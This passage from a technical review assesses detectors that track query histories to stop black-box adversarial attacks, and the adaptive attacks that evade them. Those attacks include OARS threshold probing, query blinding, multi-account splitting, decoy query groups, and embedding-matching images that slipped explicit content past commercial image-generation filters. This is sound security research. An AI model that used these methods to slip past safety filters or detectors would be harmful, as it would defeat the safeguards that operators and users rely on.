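| Blacklight | Hashes of pixel windows | Shared by all accounts | Nearest query | Rejects the query |
| PIHA | Perceptual hash | Shared by all accounts | Nearest query | Rejects the query |
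| IIoT-SDA | Neural encoder | One per account | 11 nearest queries | Rejects the query |

IIoT-SDA rejects queries but keeps a separate store for each account, so an attacker can still spread an attack over several accounts. A store shared across accounts has a different weakness, because two customers' uploads of the same news photograph will match. An attacker who only wants a particular picture refused could therefore send it first.

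### Query blinding

Chen and colleagues also devised the first adaptive attack on stateful detectors, which they call query blinding. The attacker wants to learn the classifier's output for an image x without sending anything that resembles x. A blinding function b changes x into a different-looking image, and a revealing function r estimates the output for x from the output for b(x). The simplest blinding functions rotate, shift or brighten the image by a random amount. These changes should not affect the label, so r returns the output unchanged.

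Of the eight changes, adjusting brightness worked best with NES. The attack succeeded 55% of the time, but the detector caught it 264 times per success. Chen and colleagues then trained a neural network to do the blinding, rewarding it for producing versions of an image that differed widely in pixel values but kept the same label. NES then succeeded 76% of the time and caused only 97 detections, one for every 138 queries instead of every 51. The same attack caused only 12 detections against a simpler detector that compares raw pixel values, so the first detector's trained encoder did improve detection.

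Chen and colleagues considered the need for 97 accounts a useful obstacle to attackers. They also estimated the cost of an attack that uses one account and avoids detection. If the detector stores the last 10,000 queries, the attacker can displace earlier attack queries by sending 10,000 unrelated images whenever detection is near. At $1.50 per 1,000 queries, this would cost about $1,500 for one adversarial example, compared with about $20 without the detector.

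Query blinding did worse against Blacklight. Feng and colleagues rotated each query by up to 10 degrees, and shifted and zoomed it by up to 10%. On CIFAR-10, four of six attacks never succeeded and a fifth succeeded once in 100 attempts. The sixth, Square, changes random square patches of the image and succeeded 33% of the time. Its successes took two queries on average, so they came from lucky early guesses rather than a long search that blinding had hidden.

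The changes that hide a query from the detector also obscure the effect the attacker is trying to measure. Suppose a noise pattern lowers the true label's score by 0.002 and a small rotation changes it by 0.05. If every query has a different rotation, the differences between the scores mostly reflect the rotations, and the attacker cannot tell whether the noise helped. A smaller rotation would change the scores less, but the detector would then flag the queries as similar.

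### How OARS uses the rejections

Chen and colleagues calculated that each account closure reveals about 5.6 bits of information about the secret encoder, and that copying the encoder would probably take thousands of accounts. But an attacker only needs to know how far apart two queries must be to avoid a collision, and the system reveals this whenever it accepts or rejects a query.

Feng and colleagues used this idea to build Oracle-guided Adaptive Rejection Sampling (OARS), a two-stage addition to existing black-box attacks. The first stage finds the smallest spacing that the detector accepts. For NES on CIFAR-10, it searches for a noise size σ between 0.05 and 0.5, starting at the midpoint, 0.275. It sends 20 noisy copies of the image. If the server rejects any of them, the noise is too small and the search continues between 0.275 and 0.5. Otherwise it continues between 0.05 and 0.275.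 After ten rounds and 200 queries, the attack has a noise size just large enough to avoid rejection.

The second stage runs the ordinary attack at the new spacing. If the server still rejects a query, the attack replaces it with another random one, up to a fixed number of tries. If some answers are still missing after that, it averages the ones it has.

OARS adjusts the other parts of an attack in a similar way. When the attack moves the image, it uses the smallest step that avoids a collision. When it searches for the edge of a label's region, it stops halving the distance before two queries come too close. The attacker does not need to know which detector the server uses, or even whether it uses one. The detector stays on throughout the attack.

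The wider spacing between queries makes the gradient estimate less accurate, but an attack can make progress with a rough direction. Query blinding hides a query by adding a change unrelated to the search. OARS instead enlarges the noise the search already uses, so the attacker still learns from each answer about the pattern they tried.

Li and colleagues had argued in 2020 that such evasion was close to impossible, because an adversarial example must stay near the original and an attacker therefore has to send at least some very similar images. The attacker does have to send similar images, but they can be near each other by the attacker's distance and still have different fingerprints. A rough calculation shows how small the difference can be. Blacklight rounds colour values into groups 50 levels wide. If the values are spread evenly, one that moves by 2 levels has a 4% chance of changing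 group. A window keeps its hash only if none of its 20 values changes group, which has a probability of 0.96²⁰, or about 44%. Two images that differ by 2 levels everywhere would then share fewer than half their hashes, so Blacklight would usually accept both. At a difference of 1 level, about 67% of the hashes would match and Blacklight would reject the second image. An L∞ budget of 0.05, which Feng and colleagues allow for some attacks, permits a change of almost 13 levels. Real pictures have flat areas and their values are not spread evenly, so the true limit differs from image to image.

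*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* describes the same weakness in more general terms. A detector's designer has a notion of similarity in mind but approximates it with something faster, and an attacker can look for images that differ only under the approximation. The paper exploits this weakness in a separate attack on Blacklight that needs far fewer test queries than OARS.

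The problem had already appeared in one of Blacklight's own adaptive tests. In the 2020 version of the paper, Li and colleagues imagined an attacker who knows the exact gradient and sends only the image produced at each step. Blacklight detected every such attack modelled on C&W but only 81% of those modelled on projected gradient descent. The second kind probably takes larger steps, which would make its queries less alike.

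### Results against the four detectors

Feng and colleagues added OARS to six attacks and tested them on the four detectors. They attacked Blacklight and PIHA on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity photographs in which the classifier had to recognise 307 people. They attacked IIoT-SDA on malicious software and Chen and colleagues' detector on CIFAR-10 only. Each test used 100 samples and allowed up to 100,000 queries per sample. The attacks could change each image by at most 0.05, measured as L∞ distance for NES and Square and as normalised L2 distance for the other four.

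Without OARS, none of the six attacks succeeded against Blacklight. In this baseline each attack stopped at its first rejection, which makes the detector look stronger than it would against a persistent attacker. But Li and colleagues had also reported 0% success for attackers who continued after being rejected. The table gives the results with OARS, with the average number of queries per successful attack in brackets.

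| Attack | Server's answer | Attacker's aim | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | CelebA-HQ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NES | Scores | A chosen label | 99% (1,540) | 100% (10,551) | 100% (7,719) |
| Square | Scores | Any wrong label | 93% (218) | 84% (173) | 96% (211) |
| HopSkipJump | Label only | A chosen label | 82% (1,615) | 50% (27,620) | 77% (31,512) |
| QEBA | Label only | A chosen label | 98% (1,294) | 50% (37,924) | 93% (8,931) |
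| SurFree | Label only | Any wrong label | 81% (145) | 93% (1,006) | 98% (167) |
| Boundary | Label only | Any wrong label | 98% (3,302) | 38% (4,262) | 73% (1,974) |

With only 100 samples, a difference of a few percentage points may be due to chance. When Feng and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 test on 1,000 images, NES succeeded 96% of the time, and the other five attacks succeeded between 83% and 99% of the time.

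The attacks' lowest success rates are on ImageNet, where Boundary succeeded 38% of the time and HopSkipJump and QEBA each succeeded 50% of the time. HopSkipJump and QEBA have the hardest task because they must reach a particular wrong label without seeing scores. On the same dataset, NES reached a chosen label every time with scores, and SurFree reached some wrong label 93% of the time without them. Blacklight therefore still gives partial protection if the server withholds scores and the attacker needs a specific label, though better label-only attacks could reduce it.

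PIHA did no better. On each of the three datasets, at least one attack beat it 99% or 100% of the time. The lowest rate was 46%, for Boundary on ImageNet. Five of the six attacks beat IIoT-SDA at least 97% of the time, and the sixth, Boundary, did so 30% of the time. But IIoT-SDA was already weak. SurFree had beaten it 91% of the time without OARS.

Sometimes the attacker did not need the first stage. When the attacker used SurFree and retried each rejected query with another random one, the attack beat Blacklight 79% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 93% on CelebA-HQ. SurFree does not estimate a gradient, so its queries don't need to be as tightly clustered. Retrying alone never worked against Blacklight for NES, HopSkipJump and QEBA, which do estimate a gradient.

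OARS is less suitable against Chen and colleagues' detector, because the attacker loses an account with each collision. Feng and colleagues instead used a short test to find out what kind of detector they faced. The attacker sends one image repeatedly from a first account until the system reacts, then sends it once from a second account. If the system also refuses the query from the second account, the accounts share a store. If not, the attacker can run an ordinary attack across several accounts.

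On CIFAR-10, the ordinary attacks succeeded at least 98% of the time this way. Square used 2 accounts on average, SurFree 3 and HopSkipJump 21, including the extra account for the test. Chen and colleagues' best attack had needed 97. Most of the difference comes from newer attacks needing far fewer queries, although Square and NES also benefited from seeing scores. An account count therefore goes out of date as attacks improve, even if the detector does not change.

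The extra cost of attacking a protected classifier is also small. NES needs about 900 queries against an unprotected CIFAR-10 classifier and about 1,500 against Blacklight with OARS. Commercial services charge $1 to $1.50 per 1,000 queries, so the detector adds less than $1. The largest increase was about $18, for HopSkipJump on ImageNet. These figures exclude failed attempts and the roughly 1,000 tuning queries needed once for each dataset. Time is not much of an obstacle either. Chen and colleagues report that one commercial service allows 1,800 queries a minute, so 1,540 queries take less than a minute.

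Feng and colleagues also tested OARS on text. Without Blacklight, TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with synonyms, fooled a classifier of film reviews every time. Blacklight reduced its success rate to 0% on 100 samples. An OARS version of the attack, which adds or removes words and spaces until the queries are different enough to avoid detection, succeeded 78% of the time. It changed 20% of the words on average, so a reader might well notice.

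### Attempts to repair Blacklight

To strengthen Blacklight, Feng and colleagues raised its threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 so that it would also flag queries that were less alike. Every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time on CIFAR-10, because OARS measured the new threshold and spaced its queries further apart. The false-positive rate, measured on about a million small photographs, rose from 0.2% to 0.9%. On a service that receives a million ordinary queries a day, that would raise false rejections from about 2,000 to 9,000.

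Changing how Blacklight computes fingerprints did not help either. Feng and colleagues tried four other combinations of window length and rounding, keeping the false-positive rate at 0.2%, and every attack succeeded at least 80% of the time. They also replaced Blacklight's hashes with PHash and PDQ, two established methods for recognising copies of a picture. NES with OARS succeeded 99% of the time against PHash and 96% against PDQ.

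They then ran Blacklight and PIHA together on CIFAR-10, so that an attacker had to evade both. Success rates ranged from 63% for SurFree to 95% for Square. Adding the second detector helped only a little: the rates for all six attacks were between 1 and 9 percentage points lower than against PIHA alone, and some of that difference may be chance. OARS treats the pair as one detector that rejects more often. A pair also raises more false alarms, since either detector can reject an ordinary query.

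All these versions still reject queries openly, and OARS relies on these rejections. A company could hide them by returning a random label or noisy scores for a flagged query. The attacker would then have trouble telling a collision from a real answer, although Feng and colleagues expect that an attacker could recognise random answers from their distribution.

Random labels also create a worse problem, which is that the defense can produce the error it was meant to prevent. Suppose an attacker sends an unaltered photograph of a cat twice. The second copy matches the first, so the system answers "truck", and the attacker has a wrong label for a picture they have not changed. An ordinary customer whose query causes a false alarm would also get a wrong answer, with no warning. With an open rejection, the customer at least knows to ask again or call for a human check.

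Chen and colleagues had suggested another way to reveal less, which is to wait some time after a detection before closing the account, so that the attacker does not know which query caused the closure. Blacklight cannot delay in this way because it has to decide at once whether to answer each query.

*Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) attributes these detectors' failures to comparing a new query with each stored query separately. This can mistake two similar ordinary pictures for an attack, and an attacker can evade detection by adjusting the direction and size of their steps. Later detectors look instead for patterns across many queries.

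### Attacks that leave no trail

A query history cannot help against an attack that sends too few queries to form a pattern. Even without OARS, the Square attack succeeded against PIHA on 29% of CIFAR-10 images, in three queries on average. An attacker who does not care which image the classifier gets wrong may not need to search. Chen and colleagues' classifier was 92% accurate, so someone who sends it ordinary test images can expect to find an error after about 13 images.

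Transfer attacks are the more serious gap, because the real system receives only the finished image, which resembles no stored query. The attacker may need some answers from the real system to train the substitute model, but can get them by sending varied, unrelated photographs.

Transfer has its own difficulties. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* notes that the substitute's training data must closely resemble the target's, and that building a substitute for a large model takes a lot of computing. Li and colleagues add that transfer succeeds much less often when the attacker wants a particular label. Chen and colleagues' results agree, although they attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier through a substitute trained on the same data, which favours the attacker. A single-step attack aimed at any wrong label succeeded 73.8% of the time, while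 a C&W attack aimed at a chosen label succeeded 18.8% of the time.

The designers of these detectors leave transfer attacks to a second defense. Feng and colleagues also left them out of their tests, so their success rates don't cover transfer attacks. Chen and colleagues and Li and colleagues both suggest ensemble adversarial training, which trains the classifier on adversarial examples built against several other models. In Chen and colleagues' test, it reduced the success rate of the single-step attack from 73.8% to 14.4% and that of the C&W attack with a chosen label from 18.8% to 1.0%. But it also nearly doubled the classifier's error on clean images, from 7.8% to 14.6%.

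## Query-history detectors built after the 2023 attack

Tightening Blacklight's threshold did not stop OARS, which spaced its queries further apart. Later designers therefore looked for signs of an attack that remain even when queries are widely spaced, such as how many queries belong together or how the classifier's answers change from one query to the next.

### The limits of comparing pairs

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, by Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, analyses detectors that flag a query when its features lie within a distance τ of a stored query's features. It sets an upper limit on the detection rate for any given false-positive rate. The attacker adds Gaussian noise δ with standard deviation β to an image of d values. The feature extractor H has to preserve distances roughly, so that for any two images

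K_L ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ‖H(x₁) − H(x₂)‖ ≤ K_U ‖x₁ − x₂‖.

The detector can then flag a noisy copy only if the length of the noise is at most τ/K_L. The operator can raise τ to catch larger noise, but more pairs of ordinary pictures will then match too. Let M be the average distance between two ordinary pictures and α_fp the false-positive rate. By Markov's inequality, τ can be at most K_U · M / (1 − α_fp), so the detection rate α_det satisfies

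α_det ≤ P[ ‖δ‖ ≤ R ], with R = (K_U / K_L) · M / (1 − α_fp).

Hooda and colleagues write this probability as γ(d/2, R²/2β²) / Γ(d/2), where γ is the incomplete gamma function and Γ is the complete one. The limit falls as the attacker adds more noise, and it rises as the operator accepts more false alarms.

The bound is too loose to guide a designer. Even if K_U equals K_L, it stays close to 100% until the length of the noise, about β√d, exceeds the average distance between two unrelated pictures. Suppose two unrelated CIFAR-10 pictures are 18 apart on average, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The bound then matters only once β exceeds 18/√3,072, or about 0.32, which is more than 80 colour levels out of 255. The bound also barely changes between false-positive rates of 0.1% and 1%, the range operators usually have to choose from. In addition, α_fp is the chance that one pair of pictures matches,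 whereas a real detector compares each query with a large store.

The paper also gives a bound for a simpler detector, which rounds every value to a whole number and flags exact matches:

α_det ≤ 1 − (2 − 2Φ(1/(2β)))ᵈ (1 − α_fp),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula uses the probability that the noise changes every rounded value, although changing one is enough to avoid a match. The bound is therefore valid but much looser than it needs to be.

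The experiments are more informative. Hooda and colleagues measured false positives for Blacklight's and PIHA's extractors on a million images each from ImageNet and TinyImages, the collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn. (For PIHA on ImageNet, they used 100,000 images and extrapolated.) They measured detection by adding noise at several levels to 100 images. At every level, raising the detection rate also raised the false positive rate, and the trade-off worsened as the noise grew. On ImageNet, both extractors did poorly once β exceeded 0.01. The extractors' hashes are not continuous, so the assumption about H holds only loosely.

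Larger noise also makes the estimated gradients less useful to the attacker. When the researchers followed gradients estimated with larger noise, the classifier's loss rose less. Their theorem explaining this cannot be right as printed. For a single noise pattern with β = 0.01, it implies that the estimate is almost certainly about as long as the true gradient, but the estimate would typically be about a hundredth as long. The measured effect is real, but it did not stop OARS from succeeding against Blacklight and PIHA.

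### Linking queries into groups

*Query Provenance Analysis* (QPA) uses PIHA's hashes for colour pictures but classifies whole groups of queries. The similarity of two queries is the share of hashes they have in common. QPA links each new query to the most similar earlier one, or starts a new group if their similarity is below a cutoff. The designers load 1,000 ordinary pictures at the start and set the cutoff at the 90th percentile of the similarities between them. During an attack, the linked queries form a growing tree. Noisy copies cluster around one image, then the attack moves to a new image and another cluster forms. In one test, 84% of ordinary queries had no link to any other.

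A group's score is the sum of the similarities on its links. Suppose OARS keeps each query's similarity to its nearest neighbour down to 0.3, which Blacklight would accept. After 200 queries, the group has 199 links and a score of about 60, while two nearly identical holiday photographs score at most 1. To decide whether the highest score is unusual, QPA applies Grubbs's test for outliers,

G = (Y_max − Ȳ) / s,

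where Ȳ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the scores. (The paper prints the decision rule the wrong way round; a large G indicates an outlier.) QPA repeats the test until it finds no more outliers. A small neural network then examines the shape of each suspicious group that has more than 15 queries and dismisses those that do not look like attacks. In tests with the HopSkipJump attack, removing this network raised the false-positive rate from 0% to 5.29% on average.

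In the main tests, 1% of the queries came from attacks, and QPA flagged 0.04% of ordinary queries. Blacklight and PIHA did nearly as well in most of these tests. But when the designers submitted every frame of 100 YouTube clips as a query, QPA flagged 0.23% of the frames, PIHA 23.66% and Blacklight 31.68%.

QPA keeps the 20 highest-scoring groups in memory, moves the others to disk, and clears everything every 24 hours. Searching a smaller store made it faster than Blacklight and PIHA, but it needs about 20 queries on average to detect an attack, compared with 5.

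### Following the classifier's answers over time

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (June 2026) adds evidence from the classifier's soft labels, the probabilities it gives to each class. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the probability of the original class tends to drift. Stills from a fixed camera resemble one another, as an attacker's queries do, but their probabilities should vary without a pattern.

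The first stage finds similar queries by comparing windows of pixel values, much as Blacklight does. It rounds more coarsely, into groups 80 colour levels wide instead of 50, and adds a secret offset and some random rounding up. Once it has collected 15 similar queries, the second stage takes the class predicted for the first of them and follows that class's probability through the sequence. It then applies the Ljung–Box test, which calculates

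Q = n(n + 2) Σₖ rₖ² / (n − k),

where n is the number of queries and rₖ is the correlation between probabilities k queries apart. The detector flags the sequence if so large a Q would occur less than 2.5% of the time in a sequence with no such correlation. Because this stage can dismiss false alarms, the first can afford to flag more queries.

The detector caught at least 98% of attack queries in tests with five attacks, but its false-positive rate is hard to interpret because the paper defines it both as the share of ordinary queries that are flagged and as the share of flagged queries that are ordinary. The abstract gives a maximum rate of 0.06, which is an average over the attacks; the highest single figure is 0.09. Under the first definition, a rate of 0.09 would mean 90,000 false alarms per million ordinary queries, while under the second the number could be far smaller.

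In the same tests, the designers shuffled the camera stills, which removes any pattern over time and makes the test easier for the second stage. A separate test used 100 runs of successive stills for each dataset, and the detector flagged none of them. A scene that changes steadily, such as a car driving towards the camera, could still make the probability drift without any attack.

The table compares the two designs. The processing times come from different machines, and those for the soft-label detector are total times divided by the number of queries.

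| | QPA | Soft-label detector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average queries before detection | 20 | 20 on CIFAR-10, 45 on ImageNet |
| Processing time per query | 1.9 ms on CIFAR-10, 14.5 ms on ImageNet | About 2 ms on CIFAR-10, 5 ms on ImageNet |
| Storage | Proportional to the number of queries, cleared daily | About 25 MB at most |
| OARS success rate | 4.08%, averaged over 24 tests of 100 images | 0% in 4 tests of 20 images, first stage only |

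### What the OARS results establish

QPA's designers gave OARS the detector's decision on every query, so the attack could adjust to QPA. It succeeded 4.08% of the time on average, compared with 77.63% against Blacklight and 87.72% against PIHA. The designers' 18 Blacklight results on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and CelebA-HQ are identical to those Feng and colleagues published, so they probably come from that earlier paper rather than a new run on the same images. The gap between QPA and Blacklight is too large for that to matter much. The highest success rates against QPA were 20% for Square and 18% for QEBA, both on CIFAR-10. The designers explain that these attacks sometimes succeed within ten queries, before a group is large enough for QPA to judge.

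OARS probably fails against QPA because it responds to rejections by adding more noise. QPA rejects queries that belong to a large group, and more noise does not shrink the group. In one NES attack on ImageNet, OARS stopped after 614 queries because it could not find a usable direction, even though every query was far enough from its nearest neighbour to pass a pairwise check. This is good evidence that QPA resists OARS, but much weaker evidence that it would resist an attack designed to keep groups small.

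Such an attack could try to keep queries below the similarity cutoff, so that no links form, or split them into groups of 15 or fewer. It could also build decoy groups with high scores, so that Grubbs's test finds no outlier. If one of 20 groups scores 100 and the rest score 0, G is 4.2, well above the critical value of 2.9 for that sample size. If three groups score 100, G falls to 2.3 and the test finds no outlier. QPA caught 94% of the queries when its designers ran four attacks at once on different pictures, so an attacker might need more decoys than that. However, the designers were not trying to exploit this weakness.

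QPA's designers discuss an attacker who waits for the daily reset, and estimate that an attack would take 333 days. They got this figure by dividing the average length of all their attacks, 6,721 queries, by about 20 queries a day. But the SurFree attack needs 167 queries on an unprotected CIFAR-10 classifier, and QPA detected it after 45 on average. At 45 queries a day, SurFree would take about four days. The designers also argue that larger steps would make attacks fail more often, but they report no attack built specifically to evade QPA.

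The evidence for the soft-label detector is weaker. Its designers ran OARS only against the first stage, with the HopSkipJump and Boundary attacks. OARS had to use about twice as much noise as against Blacklight, and neither attack succeeded within 50,000 queries. But in their tests neither attack beat Blacklight on CIFAR-10 either, so the results cannot show that the new detector is better than Blacklight on that dataset. Feng and colleagues had beaten Blacklight there 82% and 98% of the time with the same two attacks. The comparison on ImageNet is more useful because the attacks beat Blacklight 35% and 55% of the time.

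The attacks also seem to have been inefficient. The designers report that the attacks needed 20,000 to 35,000 queries without a defense, while QPA's designers needed 605 to 13,237 for the same attacks on the same two datasets. The limit of 50,000 queries left little room for the extra queries needed to avoid detection. With only 20 images per test, zero successes is also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%.

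The paper argues that any adaptive attack would need too much noise to be useful, but it does not report one designed for this detector. The detector's designers did build one against Blacklight that shifts a single value in every window so that the hashes no longer match. On CIFAR-10, the first stage of their own detector treats a query as similar only if more than 33 of its 45 windows match, so an attacker has to prevent about a quarter of them from matching. On ImageNet, more than 7 matches out of 75 are enough, so the attacker has to prevent nine in ten.

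The second stage has had no adaptive test, although it depends on the order of the queries. HopSkipJump sends a batch of noisy copies to estimate each gradient, and the order within a batch does not affect the estimate. An attacker could shuffle the batch, or mix in similar pictures chosen to make the probability fluctuate. Neither method is certain to work, because the probability may still drift between batches.

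### Attackers and detectors that learn

In *The Adaptive Arms Race*, Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023) measured what happens when attacker and defender adapt to each other. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. The attacker learns to set the parameters of an existing attack, such as the noise size and the number of queries per gradient estimate. In some tests, it can also rotate, crop or otherwise alter its queries.

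The detector uses a neural network to place similar queries close together. It learns how large a region around the last suspected attack query to treat as suspicious. It never openly rejects a suspicious query, but returns the second most likely label instead.

The attacks were HopSkipJump and BAGS, a guided random search along the classifier's decision boundary. Each could make up to 5,000 queries to get a chosen label for an image within an L2 distance of 3 from the original. The table gives success rates over 100 CIFAR-10 trials against an ordinarily trained classifier.

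| Attacker | Detector | BAGS | HopSkipJump |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard settings | None | 5% | 100% |
| Learned | None | 100% | 100% |
| Standard settings | Fixed region | 0% | 7% |
| Learned | Fixed region | 93% | 85% |
| Standard settings | Learned | 0% | 0% |
| Learned against the finished detector | Learned, then frozen | 30% | 2% |
| Frozen | Retrained against that attacker | 0% | 0% |
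| Both learning, attacker's best case | Both learning | 5% | 23% |
| OARS | Blacklight | 1% | 50% |
| Learned | Blacklight | 98% | 78% |
| OARS | Learned against other attacks | 0% | 50% |
| OARS | Retrained against OARS | 0% | 5% |

With the fixed region, BAGS's success rate rose from 0% to 93% once the attacker learned better settings. In the later rows, the results depend heavily on which side trained last. A BAGS attacker trained against a detector that had reduced the standard attacks' success rate to 0% succeeded 30% of the time, but more training of the detector reduced that to 0%. A success rate measured just after the detector has trained is therefore too favourable to the detector, because real attackers can study it after its release.

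The learned attacker beat Blacklight more often than OARS did, even though Blacklight hid which queries it rejected. Hiding rejections therefore does not make Blacklight safe. In this setting, OARS had to treat every answer other than its target label as a rejection, which may explain part of its lower success.

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues write that their detector offers similar protection against OARS even when it was trained only on other attacks. That was true on MNIST, where HopSkipJump with OARS succeeded 46% of the time against Blacklight and 0% against their detector. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded 50% of the time against both. Retraining their detector on OARS reduced this to 5%, but they did not then train a new attacker against the retrained detector.

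Half the queries in these trials came from attacks, a far higher share than most services would receive. With no attacks and no retraining, the detector lowered accuracy from 91.69% to between 90.48% and 90.95%. It therefore mislabelled about one in a hundred ordinary pictures that the classifier alone would have labelled correctly.

### Malware and the limits of image results

A malware classifier may describe a program as a long list of ones and zeros that record whether it has each feature, such as a particular system call or network address. An attacker can add harmless code that gives the program dozens of new features. This puts two queries far apart while the malware still works, whereas a change that large would ruin a photograph. Detectors that look for similar queries should therefore do worse on malware than on photographs.

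Rashid and Such (2023) tested their detector, MalProtect, and three earlier kinds of stateful detector against attacks that copy features from benign programs into malware. When the attacker could see only the classifier's answers, the attacks evaded the earlier detectors more than 60% of the time in most cases, but evaded MalProtect at most about 18% of the time. The comparison somewhat favours MalProtect because they had to rebuild the older detectors for malware, leaving out parts designed for images, such as Chen and colleagues' trained encoder. However, when the attacker also had the training data, attacks on Windows programs evaded one of the older detectors, PRADA, only 19.3% of the time on average.

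MalProtect uses six scores. Some measure how close a query is to earlier ones, how many features it shares with them, and whether it has unusually many features. Two others come from an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct normal programs, which reconstructs unusual ones poorly. A small model combines the scores, and if it detects an attack, MalProtect answers "malware". One of the autoencoder scores influenced the decision most, and the similarity scores mattered less.

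The attacks usually needed 100 queries or fewer, far fewer than most image attacks. MalProtect detected them after 2 to 7 queries. A detector that waits for 15 or more related queries would examine less of such an attack, even if its similarity measure worked on programs.

Rashid and Such also tested an attacker with full knowledge of MalProtect, who adds fewer features at a time and removes some at each step to look more normal. Evasion did not rise significantly and sometimes fell. However, the attacker often removed benign features that were helping the malware pass the classifier. The attacker also did not use knowledge of the system to search for changes that lower the autoencoder's score, or to test candidates on a private copy of the whole system before sending any. An attacker who did so might need only one query.

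MalProtect keeps the last 10,000 queries from all users and takes as long as 0.4 to 0.6 seconds to answer, far longer than the image detectors. Its reported storage is about 0.08 MB, or 8 bytes per query. That is too little to hold a program's list of features, so the true figure is probably higher.

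## Detectors for models that take images and text

A vision-language model takes a picture and text, and can describe the picture, answer questions about it or match it to a caption. One widely used model, CLIP, is a pair of networks that turn pictures and texts into lists of numbers called embeddings. CLIP is trained to place a picture's embedding close to that of its caption. To classify a picture, it compares the picture's embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest. An attacker can therefore aim for the embedding of any other picture or phrase, rather than just a wrong label from a fixed list.

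### Altered pictures and trusted answers

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) argues that for years adversarial examples had little practical importance, because attackers could often get the same result with a sticker or an unusual input, and people could easily question a classifier's label. Now people ask chatbots whether a news photograph is genuine or which product to buy, and platforms rely on similar models to refuse forbidden pictures. If an altered picture looks normal, the user has no reason to doubt the answer.

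Their attack needs no access to the target model. It uses projected gradient descent to find a picture x that maximises

Σ cos( f(x), f(target) ), with ‖x − source‖∞ ≤ ε,

where the sum runs over several public CLIP image encoders f. The altered picture still looks like the source, but its embedding is close to the target's. They ran 15,000 steps, usually with a budget of 8/255, and sent the results to commercial models.

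Zhang and colleagues tested filters for explicit images with ten explicit photographs that three image-generating models had refused to turn into cartoons. They altered each photograph to match each of five pictures of dolls and five of teddy bears, which gave 100 altered pictures. GPT 5.4 Image 2 accepted 94% of these, Grok-Imagine-Image-Pro 92% and Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview 82%, and the cartoons kept the explicit content. Two commercial filters that had flagged the originals also passed the altered versions. The attack needed a perturbation budget of 32/255 for pictures with prominent text, and an attentive viewer may notice traces of the target picture even at 8/255.

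This is a transfer attack, which stateful detectors cannot catch, so the operator needs a detector that can judge a single picture.

### GeoDetect's four scores

Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoDetect*, compare a picture's embedding z with the embeddings of clean pictures. They offer four scores, each of which works as a separate detector:

- The k-nearest-neighbour (k-NN) score is the mean distance from z to the k closest embeddings in a random batch of clean ones.
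- Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how quickly neighbours accumulate as the distance from z grows. With distances rⱼ to the k nearest neighbours, it is −1 / [ (1/k) Σ ln(rⱼ / r_max) ].
- Kernel density estimation (KDE) measures how densely clean embeddings surround z.
- The Mahalanobis distance, √( (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) ), measures how far z lies from the clean mean μ. The clean covariance Σ makes a deviation count for more in directions where clean embeddings vary little.

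For example, neighbours at distances of 1, 2 and 4 give an LID of 1.4, while neighbours at 3.6, 3.8 and 4 give 19. The second pattern is typical of a point well outside a cluster, whose neighbours are all at about the same distance. GeoDetect computes LID at several layers and combines the values with a logistic regression trained on clean and altered pictures.

Designers had used these scores on ordinary classifiers before. Carlini and Wagner evaded Feinman and colleagues' density score in 2017.

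Hasanebrahimi and colleagues expect altered pictures to stand out because clean embeddings fill only a small part of the available space. They found that the embeddings of vision-language models vary mostly along a few directions, more so than those of an ordinary ImageNet classifier. An attack that moves an embedding will probably move it partly in directions along which clean embeddings vary little, which leaves it further from its neighbours. Measurements on one CLIP model were consistent with this.

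They also state a theorem that if clean embeddings lie near some surface and an altered one lies far enough off it, the altered one should be further, on average, from a random clean embedding than the original was. This condition does not guarantee that result. Suppose the clean embeddings lie on a circle of radius 1. The centre is well off the circle, but its distance to every point on the circle is 1, which is less than the average distance of about 1.27 between two random points on the circle.

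A more serious problem for security is that the theory describes an attacker who moves the embedding as far as possible from clean embeddings. Zhang and colleagues' attack instead moves it towards the embedding of a real picture, where the embeddings of ordinary pictures should also lie.

### Results against unaware attackers

The tests covered CLIP with two image encoders, as well as ALBEF and TCL, which use an additional network to combine the image and text. The attacks on images had an L∞ budget of 8/255 and ten steps. On CLIP with a ResNet-50 encoder, the k-NN score had an AUC of at least 0.996 on all five classification datasets. At the threshold that caught 95% of attacks, it flagged 1.6% of clean ImageNet images and no clean images from the other four datasets. By Tramèr's conversion, the CIFAR-10 result would imply that a slow classifier exists that needs no adversarial training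 and whose accuracy under attack at 4/255 is at most five points below CLIP's accuracy on clean images.

The k-NN score did much worse when the attack targeted ALBEF's merged representation of picture and text. On ImageNet its AUC was 0.52, and catching 95% of attacks meant flagging 93.6% of clean pictures. The score uses only the image encoder's output, so an attack on a later part of the model evaded it without being designed to. LID and the Mahalanobis distance did better, with AUCs of 0.79 and 0.81.

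### GeoDetect's two adaptive tests

In the first adaptive test, the attacker knows the model and the score but not the batch of clean pictures that the detector will use. The attacker draws a different batch and maximises

L_main(z, z′) − 0.1 · S(z′),

where L_main rewards moving the embedding from z to a distant z′, and S is the k-NN or LID score. The budget of 8/255 and the ten steps appear to be the same as before. The table gives the AUC before and after the attacker took the detector into account. The task was to match photographs from two collections, Flickr30k and COCO, to their captions, and the attack altered only the image, through the image encoder.

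| Model | k-NN, Flickr30k | k-NN, COCO | LID, Flickr30k | LID, COCO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 1.00 → 0.68 | 1.00 → 0.74 | 0.98 → 0.84 | 1.00 → 0.93 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 1.00 → 0.61 | 1.00 → 0.68 | 0.99 → 0.32 | 1.00 → 0.84 |
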